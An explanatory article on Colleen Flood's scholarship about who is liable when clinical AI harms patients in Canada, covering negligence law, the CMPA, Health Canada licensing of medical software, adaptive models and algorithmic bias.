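# Colleen M. Flood on liability for AI-caused harm in Canadian health care

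## Colleen Flood's work and how Canadian malpractice law operates

Colleen M. Flood is a Canadian scholar of health law and policy and the dean of law at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario. Since 2021 she and various co-authors have published on the law of clinical AI, meaning machine-learning software that helps with diagnosis, prediction, triage or treatment in patient care. Some of this work concerns who is legally responsible, and who pays, when the software contributes to a patient's harm. Canada has no statute specific to such cases, so the patient would have to rely on the same malpractice law as someone whose surgeon cut the wrong artery.

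### Flood and the Machine MD project

Flood grew up in New Zealand, studied arts and law at the University of Auckland, and practised for three years at a large Auckland firm before earning a master's degree and a doctorate in law at the University of Toronto. In an interview, Law Times' *Colleen Flood reflects on career as healthcare policy prof and new role*, she recalled that telecommunications interested her more than health care at first, and that New Zealand's rapid privatisations got her thinking about what the state should do when private firms carry out public work. That interest led to the books and articles listed in her *2011 Curriculum Vitae*, on private health insurance, what public insurance should cover, and patients who go to court for a right to care. She taught at Dalhousie University and then at Toronto, and from 2006 to 2010 she also directed the health-services institute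 of the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, the federal funding agency. In 2014 she moved to the University of Ottawa, where she founded a centre for health law. According to Queen's Law's *Colleen M. Flood*, she began a five-year term as dean of Queen's Law on July 1, 2023. Queen's University's *Machine M.D* (2026) shows that she was still dean when she spoke there on health AI in February 2026.

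That talk took its title from Machine MD, the research project behind most of Flood's writing on AI. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research fund it. According to Queen's Law, the project aims to develop policy options for governing AI in Canadian health care through case studies and comparison with the United States, Britain, France, New Zealand and Hong Kong. Flood leads it with two other law professors, Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal and Teresa Scassa of the University of Ottawa, and two people from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto: the computer scientist Anna Goldenberg and the emergency physician Devin Singh. Singh also co-founded and runs Hero AI, a company that sells health-care AI, so he brings a developer's perspective and interests to the project. Sophie Nunnelley, a lawyer and researcher, manages the project.

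Flood wrote almost all of this work with co-authors, and some of the texts are much better evidence of her own opinions than others. The best evidence is the work she wrote with one co-author, since both answer for the whole text. This includes a 2021 book chapter on AI and health law with Régis and a 2011 article on malpractice with her long-time collaborator Bryan Thomas, which predates her AI work. Articles with three or four authors state joint positions. For example, the legal scholar Michael Da Silva is the first author and Flood the second on two 2022 papers about regulating health AI, and a reader cannot tell who originated each argument.

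*Legal concerns in health-related artificial intelligence* (Da Silva, Horsley and colleagues, 2022) set out the plan for a literature review. Flood is listed last of its twelve authors, a position that in medical journals usually marks a senior author. In the resulting review, *Cracking the code*, Nunnelley, Flood and colleagues (2025) screened 18,168 records and analysed 432 studies that discussed legal problems with health AI. Writers from different disciplines agreed that it was unclear whether developers, institutions or clinicians should bear liability when a patient comes to harm. This finding describes what other people had published up to July 2021 and is not Flood's own verdict on Canadian law.

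The workshop reports need the most careful reading, because a sentence in one may record a participant's view that Flood does not share. Machine MD and CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, held workshops where clinicians, lawyers, developers and patients discussed one technology at a time, such as a surgical "black box" recorder, a suicide-prediction tool or a system for predicting cardiac arrest. The 2023 report on a powered wheelchair with AI steering lists ten authors, with Flood fourth, followed by "the workshop participants".

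Of the publications that Queen's Law lists for Flood from 2023 to 2025, only the wheelchair report and *Cracking the code* are about AI. The rest concern primary care, the Canada Health Act, vaccination records and pandemic border controls. Her more detailed legal writing on AI therefore dates mostly from 2021 and 2022, before chatbots and AI note-takers reached ordinary clinics.

### What an injured patient has to prove

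Outside a few special schemes, a Canadian patient who wants compensation has to sue or threaten to. In every province but Quebec, the claim is usually for negligence. The patient must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached the standard of care, and that the breach caused the patient damage.

Suppose software marks a chest scan as clear, the radiologist agrees, and a tumour grows for a year before anyone finds it. A duty of care is easy to establish, since doctors owe one to their patients. The standard of care is the skill and judgement expected of a reasonable radiologist in the same circumstances, so a wrong reading does not prove a breach, because good radiologists also miss tumours. In ter Neuzen v. Korn (1995), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a doctor who follows the profession's accepted practice will generally not be negligent, unless the practice is so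 obviously risky that a layperson could see the danger. The case therefore depends heavily on expert witnesses. With a new kind of software, there may be no accepted practice for them to describe, and Jassar, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *The future of artificial intelligence in medicine*, found little guidance on liability.

The patient must also prove damage and causation by showing, on the balance of probabilities, that a competent reading would have led to a better outcome. If the tumour would probably have killed her anyway, she loses, however careless the radiologist was. *Canada's System of Liability Coverage in the Event of Medical Harm* (Lee, Rowe and colleagues, 2021), with Flood as third of four authors, stresses how hard this is in practice, because the patient carries the burden of proof, has to separate the effect of the error from that of other illness, and must first find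 the money for a lawyer.

She also has to choose whom to sue. An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that its employees commit in their work, so a hospital is liable for wrongs by its nurses and technicians. Most physicians, though, are independent contractors. The hospital grants them privileges, meaning permission to admit and treat patients there, while they bill the provincial health plan for each service and make their own clinical decisions. In Yepremian v. Scarborough General Hospital (1980), a divided Ontario Court of Appeal refused to hold a hospital liable for the negligence of a specialist who worked there on those terms. The rule has exceptions because some doctors are salaried. Doctors of BC's *About the Canadian Medical Protective Association Rebate* treats salaried doctors as a separate group whose employers look after their liability costs.

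A hospital can still be liable for its own failures, such as unsafe systems, poor vetting of tools or inadequate training. Lawyers call this direct liability, and the patient has to prove it separately from anything the doctor did.

The third possible defendant is the maker of the product. In the common-law provinces (all except Quebec), a patient who never bought the product normally also has to prove negligence, which can be careless design, careless manufacture, or a failure to warn. Sale-of-goods law imposes stricter promises about quality, but these are owed to the buyer, which for hospital software is the hospital. The leading case on warnings is Hollis v. Dow Corning, also from 1995, in which the Supreme Court held a manufacturer liable for not adequately warning surgeons that its breast implants could rupture. A maker can often meet its duty by warning the doctor instead of the patient,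 but only if the warning leaves the doctor about as well informed as the maker.

Quebec has a Civil Code in place of judge-made negligence law. This makes a modest difference to claims against doctors, where the patient must prove fault, injury and a causal link between them. The difference is larger for claims against manufacturers, distributors and suppliers. The Code makes them liable to third parties for injuries caused by a safety defect, and the patient does not have to show that anyone was careless. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the patient knew of the defect, or that nobody could have discovered it given the state of knowledge at the time. The second defence could matter a great deal for software whose errors emerge only in use.

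### The CMPA: who defends the doctor, and who pays

A patient who sues a doctor will almost certainly face lawyers paid by the Canadian Medical Protective Association (CMPA), a mutual defence fund to which about 95% of Canadian physicians belong. The CMPA can decide whether to help a member, whereas an insurer must by contract pay covered claims, so membership is not insurance, though many members think it is. The purposes listed at the start of the CMPA's act of incorporation are to protect members' honour and interests and to defend them against proceedings "unjustly brought". They do not include compensating patients.

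A New Brunswick case tested whether the CMPA is an insurer. Shirley Shannon and her husband had won a default judgment of more than $560,000 against her former psychiatrist, who had over-medicated and sexually abused her. (All sums here are in Canadian dollars.) He had left Canada and had no assets there, so the couple sued the CMPA for the money. In January 2016 Justice Tracey DeWare ruled that the CMPA was not an insurer and that its assistance was discretionary. New Brunswick law required doctors to carry liability cover, and the Canadian medical journal CMAJ reported her remark that there seemed to be "a disconnect" between that requirement and what the CMPA provides. According to *Shannon v. Canadian Medical Protective Association, NBQB 2016*, by the local law firm Foster & Company, she left it to the medical college and the government to resolve the problem.

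In *Shannon v. Canadian Medical Protective Association*, Larlee (2017), writing for a unanimous appeal court, declined to review whether the CMPA is an insurer. She dismissed the case because the damages flowed from sexual assault, which no malpractice policy on the Canadian market would have covered either. The psychiatrist had also never asked the CMPA for help. Lee and colleagues are right that the CMPA's council may refuse a member without giving reasons, but *Shannon* does not show it refusing to help with an ordinary negligence claim. DeWare described the CMPA's working rule as helping anyone who was a member at the time of the incident, provided the matter arose from medical care. A claim that a doctor relied carelessly on software would presumably qualify.

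In practice the CMPA pays a lot of money to a small number of people. CMPA's *2025 Annual Report* counts 119,308 members and 726 new lawsuits served on them that year. Members' lawsuits that ended in 2025 came out like this:

| Outcome | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed, discontinued or abandoned | 669 | 63% |
| Settled with the patient | 342 | 32% |
| Judgment for the physician | 35 | 3% |
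| Judgment for the patient | 16 | 2% |

Patients received $341 million. Only 51 of the 1,062 cases ended in a judgment, and settlements set no precedent, which helps explain why courts take so long to decide how old rules apply to a new technology. The CMPA can also afford long lawsuits, with investments of about $6 billion at the end of 2025. Lee and colleagues cite an Ontario judge who accused CMPA-funded lawyers of a "scorched earth policy" for contesting every point in a patient's case.

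Governments cover much of the cost of CMPA fees. The association insists in *Fees and payment* that members pay the fees entirely themselves, but adds that every province and territory has agreed to reimburse some of the cost as part of doctors' overall pay. In Ontario, the doctor bears a fixed base amount and the province refunds the rest, so the province absorbs any rise in fees. Under the 2025 schedule in the Government of Ontario's *Medical Liability Protection Reimbursement Program*, an obstetrician paid $60,552 and got back $53,342, or 88%. A family doctor paid $4,488 and got back $3,463, or 77%, while an anesthesiologist got back only 37%. Manitoba refunds everything above $1,000, according to Doctors Manitoba's *CMPA fee change*, which is about 41% of the province's average 2026 fee of $1,704.

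Those figures are hard to reconcile with the statement by Lee and colleagues that provinces cover 80% to 100% of fees for all physicians. That range may have been fair when fees were higher, since a fixed base takes a bigger share of a smaller fee, but it does not match what many doctors get back now. Lee and colleagues are still right that public money helps finance the doctor's side of a malpractice suit, while patients have to finance their own.

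### Which government controls what

The constitution divides authority over clinical AI between the federal and provincial governments. The federal government controls the sale of medical devices, including some software, through its health department, Health Canada, which licenses those that are safe and effective enough to be sold. *Will AI replace my physician?* (Torys, 2024) cites the department's 2019 guidance on which software counts. A manufacturer with a licence can still be negligent. The federal government also tried to pass a general AI statute, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but the bill died when Parliament was prorogued before the 2025 election, according to *Artificial intelligence in Canadian health care*, by the law firm MLT Aikins.

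Nearly everything that happens after the sale falls under provincial jurisdiction. Provinces fund and regulate hospitals, which decide what software to buy and how staff should use it. The constitution also gives provinces power over "property and civil rights", which covers negligence, contracts, insurance and the professions. Provincial superior courts hear malpractice suits, and the Supreme Court of Canada, as the final court of appeal, keeps negligence law broadly uniform across the common-law provinces. Only a provincial legislature could change the compensation system itself, and one province could do so without the others.

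Provinces leave the supervision of doctors largely to medical colleges, which are regulators rather than schools. A college licenses physicians, sets professional rules, requires liability coverage and disciplines members. Doctors have a large role in running the colleges. In Newfoundland and Labrador, seven of the 16 council members are elected by their peers, according to CPSNL's *2025 Annual Report*. Colleges have begun to deal with AI directly. Bottrell (2026) notes in *The Use of AI in Clinical Contexts Could Harm Trust* that Ontario's college permits AI in clinical work and in some cases encourages it. Doctors are far more likely to face a college matter than a lawsuit. The CMPA opened 6,076 college matters in 2025, more than eight for every lawsuit served. However, patients cannot get damages by complaining to a college.

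## Doctors, hospitals and developers: who is liable when clinical AI harms a patient

Régis and Flood (2021), in *AI and Health Law*, warned that promising AI may spread slowly in Canadian health care because it is unclear what current law requires, including what a user must do to avoid a tort claim. Tort law covers civil wrongs, here mainly negligence. Canada governs health care through direct regulation, self-regulation by the professions and tort law, and in their view nobody had assessed whether this mixture encourages good AI and deters bad AI. They wanted clearer rules and evidence on whether the existing laws need reform. Bourassa Forcier, Khoury and Vézina (2020), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, had already described doctors' reluctance to use AI because of legal uncertainty, though they cited no survey to show how common it was.

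Machine MD's workshops discussed liability one AI tool at a time. The most useful workshop on this question covered software for predicting cardiac arrest at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids). Flood was in the workshop's small group on liability.

### An alarm that is nearly always false

Anna Goldenberg, who co-leads Machine MD and helped develop the predictor, presented it in October 2022. She was motivated by the case of a nine-year-old boy who broke his femur skiing. A clot formed during surgery, his heart stopped, and he was left with brain damage. Goldenberg put survival after cardiac arrest at about 14% overall and 36% for people already in hospital, so it is far better to prevent an arrest than to treat one. The monitors in an intensive care unit produce more data than staff can follow. Her team's model uses those data to estimate the risk of cardiac arrest early enough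 for someone to act.

The trouble is that arrests are rare. Nunnelley, Goldenberg and colleagues (2023) reported in *Machine MD* that the unit has only about 100 a year. Goldenberg projected that assessing 30 beds every five minutes, all year round, would produce about 30,000 false positives.

The workshop report stops at that total, but the rates can be calculated. One check every five minutes makes 288 a day for each bed, or about 3.15 million a year for 30 beds. If 30,000 of those checks raise a false alarm, the false-alarm rate is just under 1%. Even that rate means 300 false alarms for every arrest, and about 82 a day in a single unit. An algorithm with half the error rate would still raise 150 false alarms per arrest.

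Goldenberg worried about alarm fatigue, where staff hear so many false alarms that they stop responding to real ones. Her team therefore widened the tool's purpose, and it now scores the risk that a patient will deteriorate within a two-hour window. Doctors weigh that score with everything else they know. She said the tool would still make mistakes, and that the doctors working with her team accepted final responsibility for treatment.

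A reasonable doctor who gets the original kind of alarm should probably go to the bedside, check the other monitors and base treatment on all the evidence. Giving risky treatment every time would be hard to defend, because almost none of those patients would be about to arrest. Ignoring the alarm would also be hard to defend, because a child could die and a look at the bedside takes a few minutes. But a court would have to ask what is reasonable for someone who gets dozens of these alarms on top of a full workload, perhaps with no accepted practice to follow.

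### The doctor

Vanessa Gruben, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, gave the workshop's talk on liability. She described several ways a doctor could become liable. The doctor might follow a wrong assessment, disregard a correct one, or respond to a false alarm with an intervention that injures the patient. If the predictor one day becomes standard practice, a doctor could also be liable for not using it. Gruben's clearest example of possible negligence was a professional who relies on the predictor and ignores all other physiological signs.

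Workshop participants disagreed about how likely doctors were to weigh an AI tool's output carefully. One thought that overstretched staff would "almost certainly rely on the machine" and found the idea of a busy doctor carefully weighing its output somewhat mythical. Others replied that over-reliance should count as a breach of the standard of care. Both could be right, but the patient might still struggle to prove negligence. If most doctors come to rely on the tool, doing so may become accepted practice, which usually protects a doctor from a finding of negligence.

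A doctor's conduct is even harder to judge when the software gives no reasons. *Trust, Tort Law and The Integration of Black Box Artificial Intelligence* (Stedman and Brudno, 2021) examined "black box" tools, whose analysis nobody can trace step by step. Ian Stedman is a legal scholar, and Michael Brudno is a computer scientist who worked on the SickKids predictor and so has a developer's stake in who is liable. They thought a court was unlikely to excuse a doctor who harmed a patient by following such a tool's unverifiable advice over their own assessment. To them, the standard of care seemed to require doctors to understand their tools deeply, which is impossible with a black box.

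Flood's group at the cardiac arrest workshop suggested that, without an explanation of the tool's output, a doctor who overrules it might also struggle to justify that decision and so face a higher risk of liability if the patient is harmed. She still seems safer from liability than a doctor who follows the tool, because she can at least explain her own reasoning from the patient's condition.

False alarms can also lead to claims other than negligence. A workshop in March 2022 discussed a tool that reads Twitter posts for signs of suicide risk. In the report by Mercer, Nunnelley and colleagues (2023), in *Machine MD*, the law professor Jennifer Chandler noted that a clinician who failed to act on a detected risk could be liable, but one who acted overzealously could face claims for battery or false imprisonment. Flood was also in that workshop's liability group, which raised automation bias,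 the tendency to defer to software without using one's own judgement.

Liability for failing to use AI is still hypothetical, but many of these writers expect it. Paul Harte, a malpractice trial lawyer, said in Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial intelligence-powered liability shakes up the medical field* that physicians and hospitals would at some point be held liable for not using it. In their 2019 article, *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, the law professors Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau feared that tort law itself would cause over-reliance on AI. They reasoned that once software diagnoses better than people do, a doctor takes a legal risk by overruling it, so doctors defer, and eventually few may have the skill to catch its mistakes. The article is on the reading list in Queen's University's *Machine MD*, and Froomkin was in the same cardiac arrest group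 as Flood.

One remedy is a standard of care that requires a doctor to be "meaningfully involved in reviewing the diagnostic decision". Stedman and Brudno took up that idea from Froomkin and his co-authors but doubted that it could work for a black box. The doctor can ask whether she would have reached the same conclusion, but she cannot compare her reasoning with the software's. The fear of over-reliance makes sense for software that reads scans more accurately than radiologists, but much less for the original SickKids alarm, which no court would expect a doctor to follow 82 times a day.

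Even a careless doctor may escape liability if the patient cannot prove that the carelessness caused the injury. Stedman and Brudno pointed out that a patient who receives a wrong AI-aided diagnosis was already ill and might have suffered the same injury without the software. The claim is stronger if the doctor acted on the error and made things worse, for example by prescribing a harmful drug. A family suing over a missed arrest would have to show that a timely response would probably have prevented the harm to the child.

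### The hospital

Gruben explained that a hospital could be directly liable if it failed to vet the predictor, monitor its use or train staff properly. It is also liable for its nurses' negligence, but usually not for its physicians', which could produce odd results in an intensive care unit. If a nurse carelessly silences a correct alarm, the hospital is liable, but if a doctor carelessly dismisses the same alarm, the hospital is usually liable only if the patient can also prove that the hospital itself did something wrong.

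Alarm fatigue could be one way to prove that. A hospital that installed a system with 300 false alarms for every real arrest would struggle to put all the blame on staff who stopped responding to them. Gruben did not discuss this scenario, but it fits her description of a hospital's duty to run safe systems.

Flood's group was concerned about hospitals with less money. If the predictor became part of the standard of care, some regions might not be able to get it. Others might buy it but lack the expertise to keep recalibrating it, and an AI tool can become less accurate without recalibration. The group wanted it made clear which institution is responsible for this oversight, especially for tools that Health Canada does not regulate. Bourassa Forcier and colleagues thought that existing case law points to limited liability for a hospital that cannot afford AI at all. That is fair to the hospital,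 but a patient's legal protection could then depend on where she lives.

As AI tools become more autonomous, some liability could move from the surgical team to the hospital that chose the technology. Nathan Cortez, an American law professor, made this prediction at a workshop on the OR Black Box, a system that records operations and uses AI and human analysts to look for errors. *Machine MD* (Davidson, Nunnelley et al., 2023) reports that he expected liability to stay with the team as long as it makes the decisions. The recordings might also make malpractice cases easier to decide, because courts now depend on rival experts who reconstruct events from the records. But Cortez noted that most American states protect hospitals' internal quality reviews from disclosure, so a patient might never get the video. He was describing American law, and a Canadian court could treat the recordings differently.

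Stedman and Brudno expected that, until regulators or legislatures acted, some hospitals would promise to cover doctors sued after using an approved tool. They thought the big teaching hospitals would do this first, because those hospitals have the money and data to build their own software. SickKids is such a hospital, and its staff helped develop the predictor. A patient there might therefore have a claim against the hospital both for how it used the predictor and for how its staff designed it.

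### The developer

Gruben said that flawed data or an error in the model could make a developer liable in negligence. The duty to warn users about known risks continues after the sale, so the developer has to disclose new problems as they appear. A developer may have a defence if someone misused the product.

However, it is hard to say when a wrong prediction means that the product is defective. Lara Khoury, a McGill law professor, discussed this at a workshop on "digital twins", virtual copies of a patient or an organ for trying out treatments. According to the report by Mercer, Nunnelley and colleagues (2023) in *Machine MD*, she listed biased data and a failure to allow for the setting where people will use the tool as possible design defects. But she added that some risk of error is normal in learning systems and does not necessarily show a defect or negligence. For example, the 30,000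 false alarms a year in the SickKids figures could come from a model that works exactly as its makers intended.

Khoury also considered the defence that nobody could have known about a defect when the product came out. She thought it could only work for a while, because developers have to keep looking for defects and release updates promptly. *Machine MD* (Nunnelley, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that Lorian Hardcastle, a law professor at the University of Calgary, observed in the workshop on the AI-steered wheelchair that regulators usually assess a medical device at one point in time, while an algorithm may keep changing. She advised developers to build in as many redundant safety features as possible, but warned against demanding perfection, since frightened developers might withdraw devices that disabled people need. Suing the regulator is unlikely to help an injured patient,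 because Canadian courts have generally rejected such claims, including ones over jaw and breast implants.

A tool's purpose can change as well as its algorithm. Both Gruben and Flood's group noted that the move from predicting arrests to predicting deterioration made the standard of care less certain. No one can say whether doctors used a score reasonably unless the doctors knew exactly what it measured. The group that examined the suicide tool, which also included Flood, thought a developer's liability might depend on whether it marketed the tool for suicide prevention or for mental health assessment. If the developer knew of misuse, it might have to add warnings.

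The learned intermediary rule, which lets a maker warn the doctor instead of the patient, also shifts risk to doctors. Stedman and Brudno explained that if the maker properly discloses the risks and the doctor does not pass them on, the doctor alone may be liable for the failure to warn. They feared that this would discourage doctors from using black-box tools. Makers also face a problem with software that keeps learning, because new data can create risks faster than anyone can check and disclose them.

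Developers can also use contracts to protect themselves. The law firm Torys advises makers of health AI to consider putting clear limitations in their terms of use. Gruben warned that clauses excluding liability could shift more of the risk to hospitals and health-care providers, and Flood's group suggested that such clauses and waivers might need regulatory oversight. A clause would not normally prevent a patient who never signed the contract from suing the developer, but it could determine whether a hospital that has paid her can recover any of the money from it. Bourassa Forcier and colleagues noted that Quebec law restricts waivers of liability for bodily injury.

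### Whether existing law is good enough

Bourassa Forcier and colleagues gave the most optimistic Canadian answer, arguing that existing law is sufficient, in most cases, for developers and users to work out who would be responsible for harm. They tested this argument on a hypothetical patient, Ms. Lafrance, with a four-millimetre lung nodule. In the example, accepted practice is to repeat the scan every three months. To save money, her doctor relies on a new AI tool instead and tells her that she does not have cancer. Six months later, the nodule measures fifteen millimetres and is malignant.

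They wrote that the doctor is arguably negligent because he delegated the diagnosis to the software instead of treating its output like a colleague's advice. They compared him to a pharmacist who trusts a drug-interaction program without reading the patient's file, a practice Quebec law has long treated as a ground for liability. Ms. Lafrance would have less chance of succeeding against the AI company. Every diagnostic tool makes some mistakes, so a single wrong answer does not prove a defect or negligence. She would need further evidence, such as a malfunction that distorted the data or a failure to warn about the tool's limits.

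The example supports the paper's conclusion, but it is an easy case because the doctor departed from a clear protocol. Suppose he had ordered every scan on time and the software had misread one in a way that a careful doctor would not have noticed. He would probably not be negligent, and the company might not be either. In that case, the law would clearly leave Ms. Lafrance without compensation. So existing law can be "sufficient" in the paper's sense, meaning that the parties can predict their responsibility, without compensating an injured patient.

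They recognized that patients fare differently across the country, and suggested that the common-law provinces might borrow Quebec's stricter rules for manufacturers. A Quebec doctor may also be liable for a malfunctioning device, on the same warranty terms as its seller, even if the doctor was careful. But Quebec's rules would not help much when the error is a known limit of the tool.

Other writers are less satisfied with the present law. Dugeri (2024), in *Rethinking Tort Liability Regimes for AI-Related Claims in Canada and Europe*, argued that traditional liability schemes cannot deal with how hard it is to prove harm from AI and decide who is responsible for it. The British Columbia Law Institute, in its *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, which covers autonomous AI in general, recommended adapting tort law, partly because such systems can be unpredictable and hard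 to explain. Harte, the malpractice lawyer, however, thinks current legal structures will be adequate. The liability group at the digital twins workshop, which did not include Flood, could not agree whether new law was necessary.

Stedman and Brudno mostly wanted to make it easier for doctors to use AI safely. They preferred that regulators test black-box tools before sale, so that doctors could rely on them much as they rely on approved drugs. If that proved impossible, legislatures could protect doctors who followed agreed standards. Such protection might well speed up adoption, but it would not help an injured patient unless someone else had to pay. They also urged developers to show which part of a scan or signal led to a recommendation, but cited research suggesting that people trust transparent tools more and then miss obvious mistakes.

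### No leading case yet

In 2021, Stedman and Brudno found no Canadian or American case law on the standard of care for doctors who use AI decision support. Canadian Lawyer's *AI in clinical decision-making* likewise reported that Canadian courts had issued no landmark ruling dividing liability in a malpractice case involving AI, but the article is undated, so they may have issued one since. *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025), an international legal guide from Chambers and Partners, still looked to claims about ordinary software for guidance.

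They expected future claims to name more defendants, including developers and vendors. They also thought that as software becomes more autonomous and harder to override in real time, it may be harder to treat clinicians or hospitals as bearing most of the risk. This goes further than Cortez's 2022 prediction that liability would move from the doctor to the hospital. For a patient, more defendants could improve the chance of finding one who can pay, but could also mean facing more lawyers and hiring more experts.

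Canada has no leading case on harm caused by clinical AI, but patients may still have been harmed and made claims. A doctor, hospital or developer may have settled such a claim out of court.

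## Regulation as a way to prevent harm before anyone sues

A court can examine a clinical AI tool only after a patient has been hurt and has sued. Flood and her co-authors expect judges to settle many liability questions over time in such cases, but they have written more about rules that apply before a tool reaches a patient. *Regulating the Safety of Health-Related Artificial Intelligence* (Da Silva, Flood, Goldenberg and Singh, 2022) concentrates on Health Canada because its licensing decisions apply across the country. Goldenberg and Singh both develop medical AI, so they might have to comply with the stricter rules the paper proposes.

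They gave two examples of what can go wrong. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended the wrong cancer treatments. Someone caught the errors before doctors used the system on patients, but the developers did not disclose them for more than a year. The Epic Sepsis Model, which searches health records for signs of a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases.

### How Health Canada licenses software

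The Food and Drugs Act defines a medical device by its purpose, so software counts if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, even without hardware. Health Canada's 2019 guidance excludes software that meets four conditions: it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or signal; it displays, analyses or prints medical information; it only supports a professional's decision; and its maker does not intend it to replace clinical judgement. Scheduling systems, electronic records and wellness apps are also outside the rules.

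Da Silva, Flood and Herder (2022), in *Regulation of Health-Related Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices*, worried that one could read this exclusion to cover any tool that merely assists a doctor, and so almost all health AI. That reading seems too broad, because software must meet all four conditions to be excluded, and a program that analyzes X-rays fails the first. The exclusion matters more for tools that work from written records, such as a program that matches symptoms and test results with recommended practice.

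If the software is a device, the maker places it in one of four risk classes, based on how serious the patient's condition is and how far the software's output determines care. Da Silva, Flood and Herder described what each class requires. The two heart examples below come from a medical review, *Revolutionising Acute Cardiac Care With Artificial Intelligence*.

| Class | Example | What the maker needs |
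|---|---|---|
| I | Software that measures range of motion in rehabilitation | No device licence, but basic safety and labelling rules apply |
| II | Analysis of heart tracings for non-critical conditions | A device licence and a quality-management certificate, but no study results |
| III | Real-time diagnosis of heart attacks | The same, plus evidence from studies |
| IV | A system that senses, interprets and treats a condition with no human involved | The same, plus detailed information from clinical studies |

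The SickKids cardiac arrest predictor, for example, analyses signals from bedside monitors, so the exclusion for decision support would not apply. A missed arrest could kill a child, which suggests the predictor belongs in Class III. A company that wanted to sell it would therefore have to get the quality certificate from an outside auditor and send Health Canada evidence from studies. Health Canada could ask for more information or refuse the licence.

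But the licensing rules cover only importing, selling and formal clinical trials. If SickKids used its own predictor only on its own patients, it would not need a federal licence, and the main safeguard would be the hospital's own duty to vet its tools. Leasing the predictor to another hospital would count as a sale and could require a Class III licence.

### Software that changes after approval

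In 2022, Canadian rules made it nearly impossible to license "adaptive" software, which keeps learning from new patients. The maker had to show that the software performed as intended. For higher-risk devices, it also had to apply for an amended licence whenever it made a significant change, so a model that changed every week would constantly need amendments. Health Canada had not approved any adaptive tools.

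Parliament had created a possible solution in 2019, a special pathway that lets the health minister write separate rules for unusually novel products. Health Canada planned to use it for adaptive AI. Da Silva, Flood and Herder saw some promise in the pathway, partly because it can cover the use of a product as well as its sale, and so could reach tools that hospitals build for themselves. But they feared that Health Canada would let products in easily and promise to watch them later. They pointed to an American programme that had done this with drugs and run into several safety problems. They wanted makers of adaptive AI to prove safety and effectiveness before sale in a clinical trial, normally a randomised one, with federal money to help start-ups pay for it.

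Health Canada now handles many changes within the ordinary licensing system. It issued its final guidance on machine-learning devices on February 5, 2025, according to Fasken's *Pre-Market Considerations for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), and the current version on Health Canada's *Guidance documents on medical devices* is dated April 1, 2026. A maker can now submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes how it intends to modify the model. Once Health Canada authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without amending the licence, according to NSF's *New Health Canada Guidance Documents for Medical Devices Published (March/April 2026)* (2026). Other changes, especially to software, now face a stricter test.

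For a licensed version of the SickKids predictor, a plan might cover yearly retraining on new monitor data. Using a plan to switch from predicting arrests to predicting any deterioration would be much harder to justify, since that changes what the score means. So the 2022 gap has closed for updates that a maker can describe beforehand. Software that continually rewrites itself is harder to cover with a plan, because nobody can list its changes in advance. Health Canada has not adopted a general presumption in favour of randomised trials, and its 2026 guidance on clinical evidence also recognises data from ordinary care.

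### Relying on the doctor to catch mistakes

Da Silva and colleagues objected most strongly to the idea that software needs less scrutiny when a doctor oversees it. They pointed out that drugs must be tested even though a doctor has to prescribe them. Most doctors cannot find a hidden flaw in an AI tool on their own, and cautious ones may avoid a useful tool if no regulator has cleared it. They wanted Health Canada to remove the exemption and to stop automatically putting software in a lower risk class because a doctor oversees it.

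The comparison with drugs is persuasive for software whose errors look just like its correct answers, but weaker for a program that shows a doctor a published guideline she can read herself.

They also criticised Health Canada for letting makers choose their products' risk class without publishing how often it corrects their choices. However, the department confirms the class when it reviews an application, according to FDAnews' *Canada Releases Final Guidance on Software as a Medical Device*. This review does not happen when a maker decides its product is Class I, or not a device at all, because the maker then does not apply for a device licence.

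These gaps appear to remain open. None of the five guidance documents from spring 2026 that NSF summarised extends licensing to decision support or to tools that a hospital builds for itself. Health Canada also still lists the 2019 guidance on which software counts as a device, though the listed date doesn't prove that the text is unchanged. The companion document of examples is also listed under 2019, yet Health Canada's *Software as a medical device (SaMD)* (2022) records an update in November 2022.

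### Tools that work worse for some patients

Software can be accurate on average and still fail a particular group. For example, it might diagnose skin cancer well in white patients but badly in people of colour, because developers trained it on too few images of darker skin. More data will not help if the records reflect prejudice. Henderson, Flood and Scassa (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Healthcare*, noted that emergency staff have wrongly attributed Indigenous patients' visits to alcohol, and software trained on such records could repeat the error. Adaptive software may also improve mostly for the kinds of patients it is used on most often.

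Henderson and colleagues looked at three ways such a patient could seek redress and found all of them weak. In negligence, she would have to prove that the design was defective, that a reasonable and safer alternative existed, and that the defect caused her injury. Proving this is very hard if even the developer cannot explain the model.

She could instead complain under human rights legislation, which binds private companies as well as governments. She would have to show that race, sex or another protected characteristic was a factor in how the clinic treated her, and it is unclear how much the characteristic must have influenced the software's output. Contracts may keep the training data secret. Tribunals are also slow and award little money.

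The third route is the equality guarantee in the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which applies to governments and to bodies such as hospitals when they carry out a specific government programme. *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) shows that such a claim is hard to prove. A Métis prisoner challenged risk-assessment tools that the prison service had not shown to be accurate for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court rejected his equality claim because he had to prove that the tools actually overestimated or underestimated the risk for Indigenous prisoners, not just that they had a greater chance of error.

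But Ewert won on another ground. A statute required the prison service to take reasonable steps to keep its information accurate, and the service had not checked the tools. This supports the article's main conclusion, that rules requiring checks in advance are more promising than lawsuits afterwards. It is much easier for a claimant to prove that nobody did a check than to prove what a biased tool did to him.

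All three articles argued that Health Canada should treat bias as a safety problem. Henderson and colleagues proposed that developers disclose their training data and what they designed the model to optimise, and that Health Canada consider requiring independent audits. If representative data did not exist, a label could warn doctors, though they recognised that developers might use such warnings to shift liability onto doctors and hospitals. Da Silva, Flood and Herder thought it premature to ban every tool without representative data, since a ban could deprive underrepresented patients of useful care.

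Health Canada has moved a long way towards this position. Its guidance on machine-learning devices now covers bias, though the guidance is not legally binding. Licence conditions are binding, and NSF notes that they can require a maker to collect data on under-represented patients.

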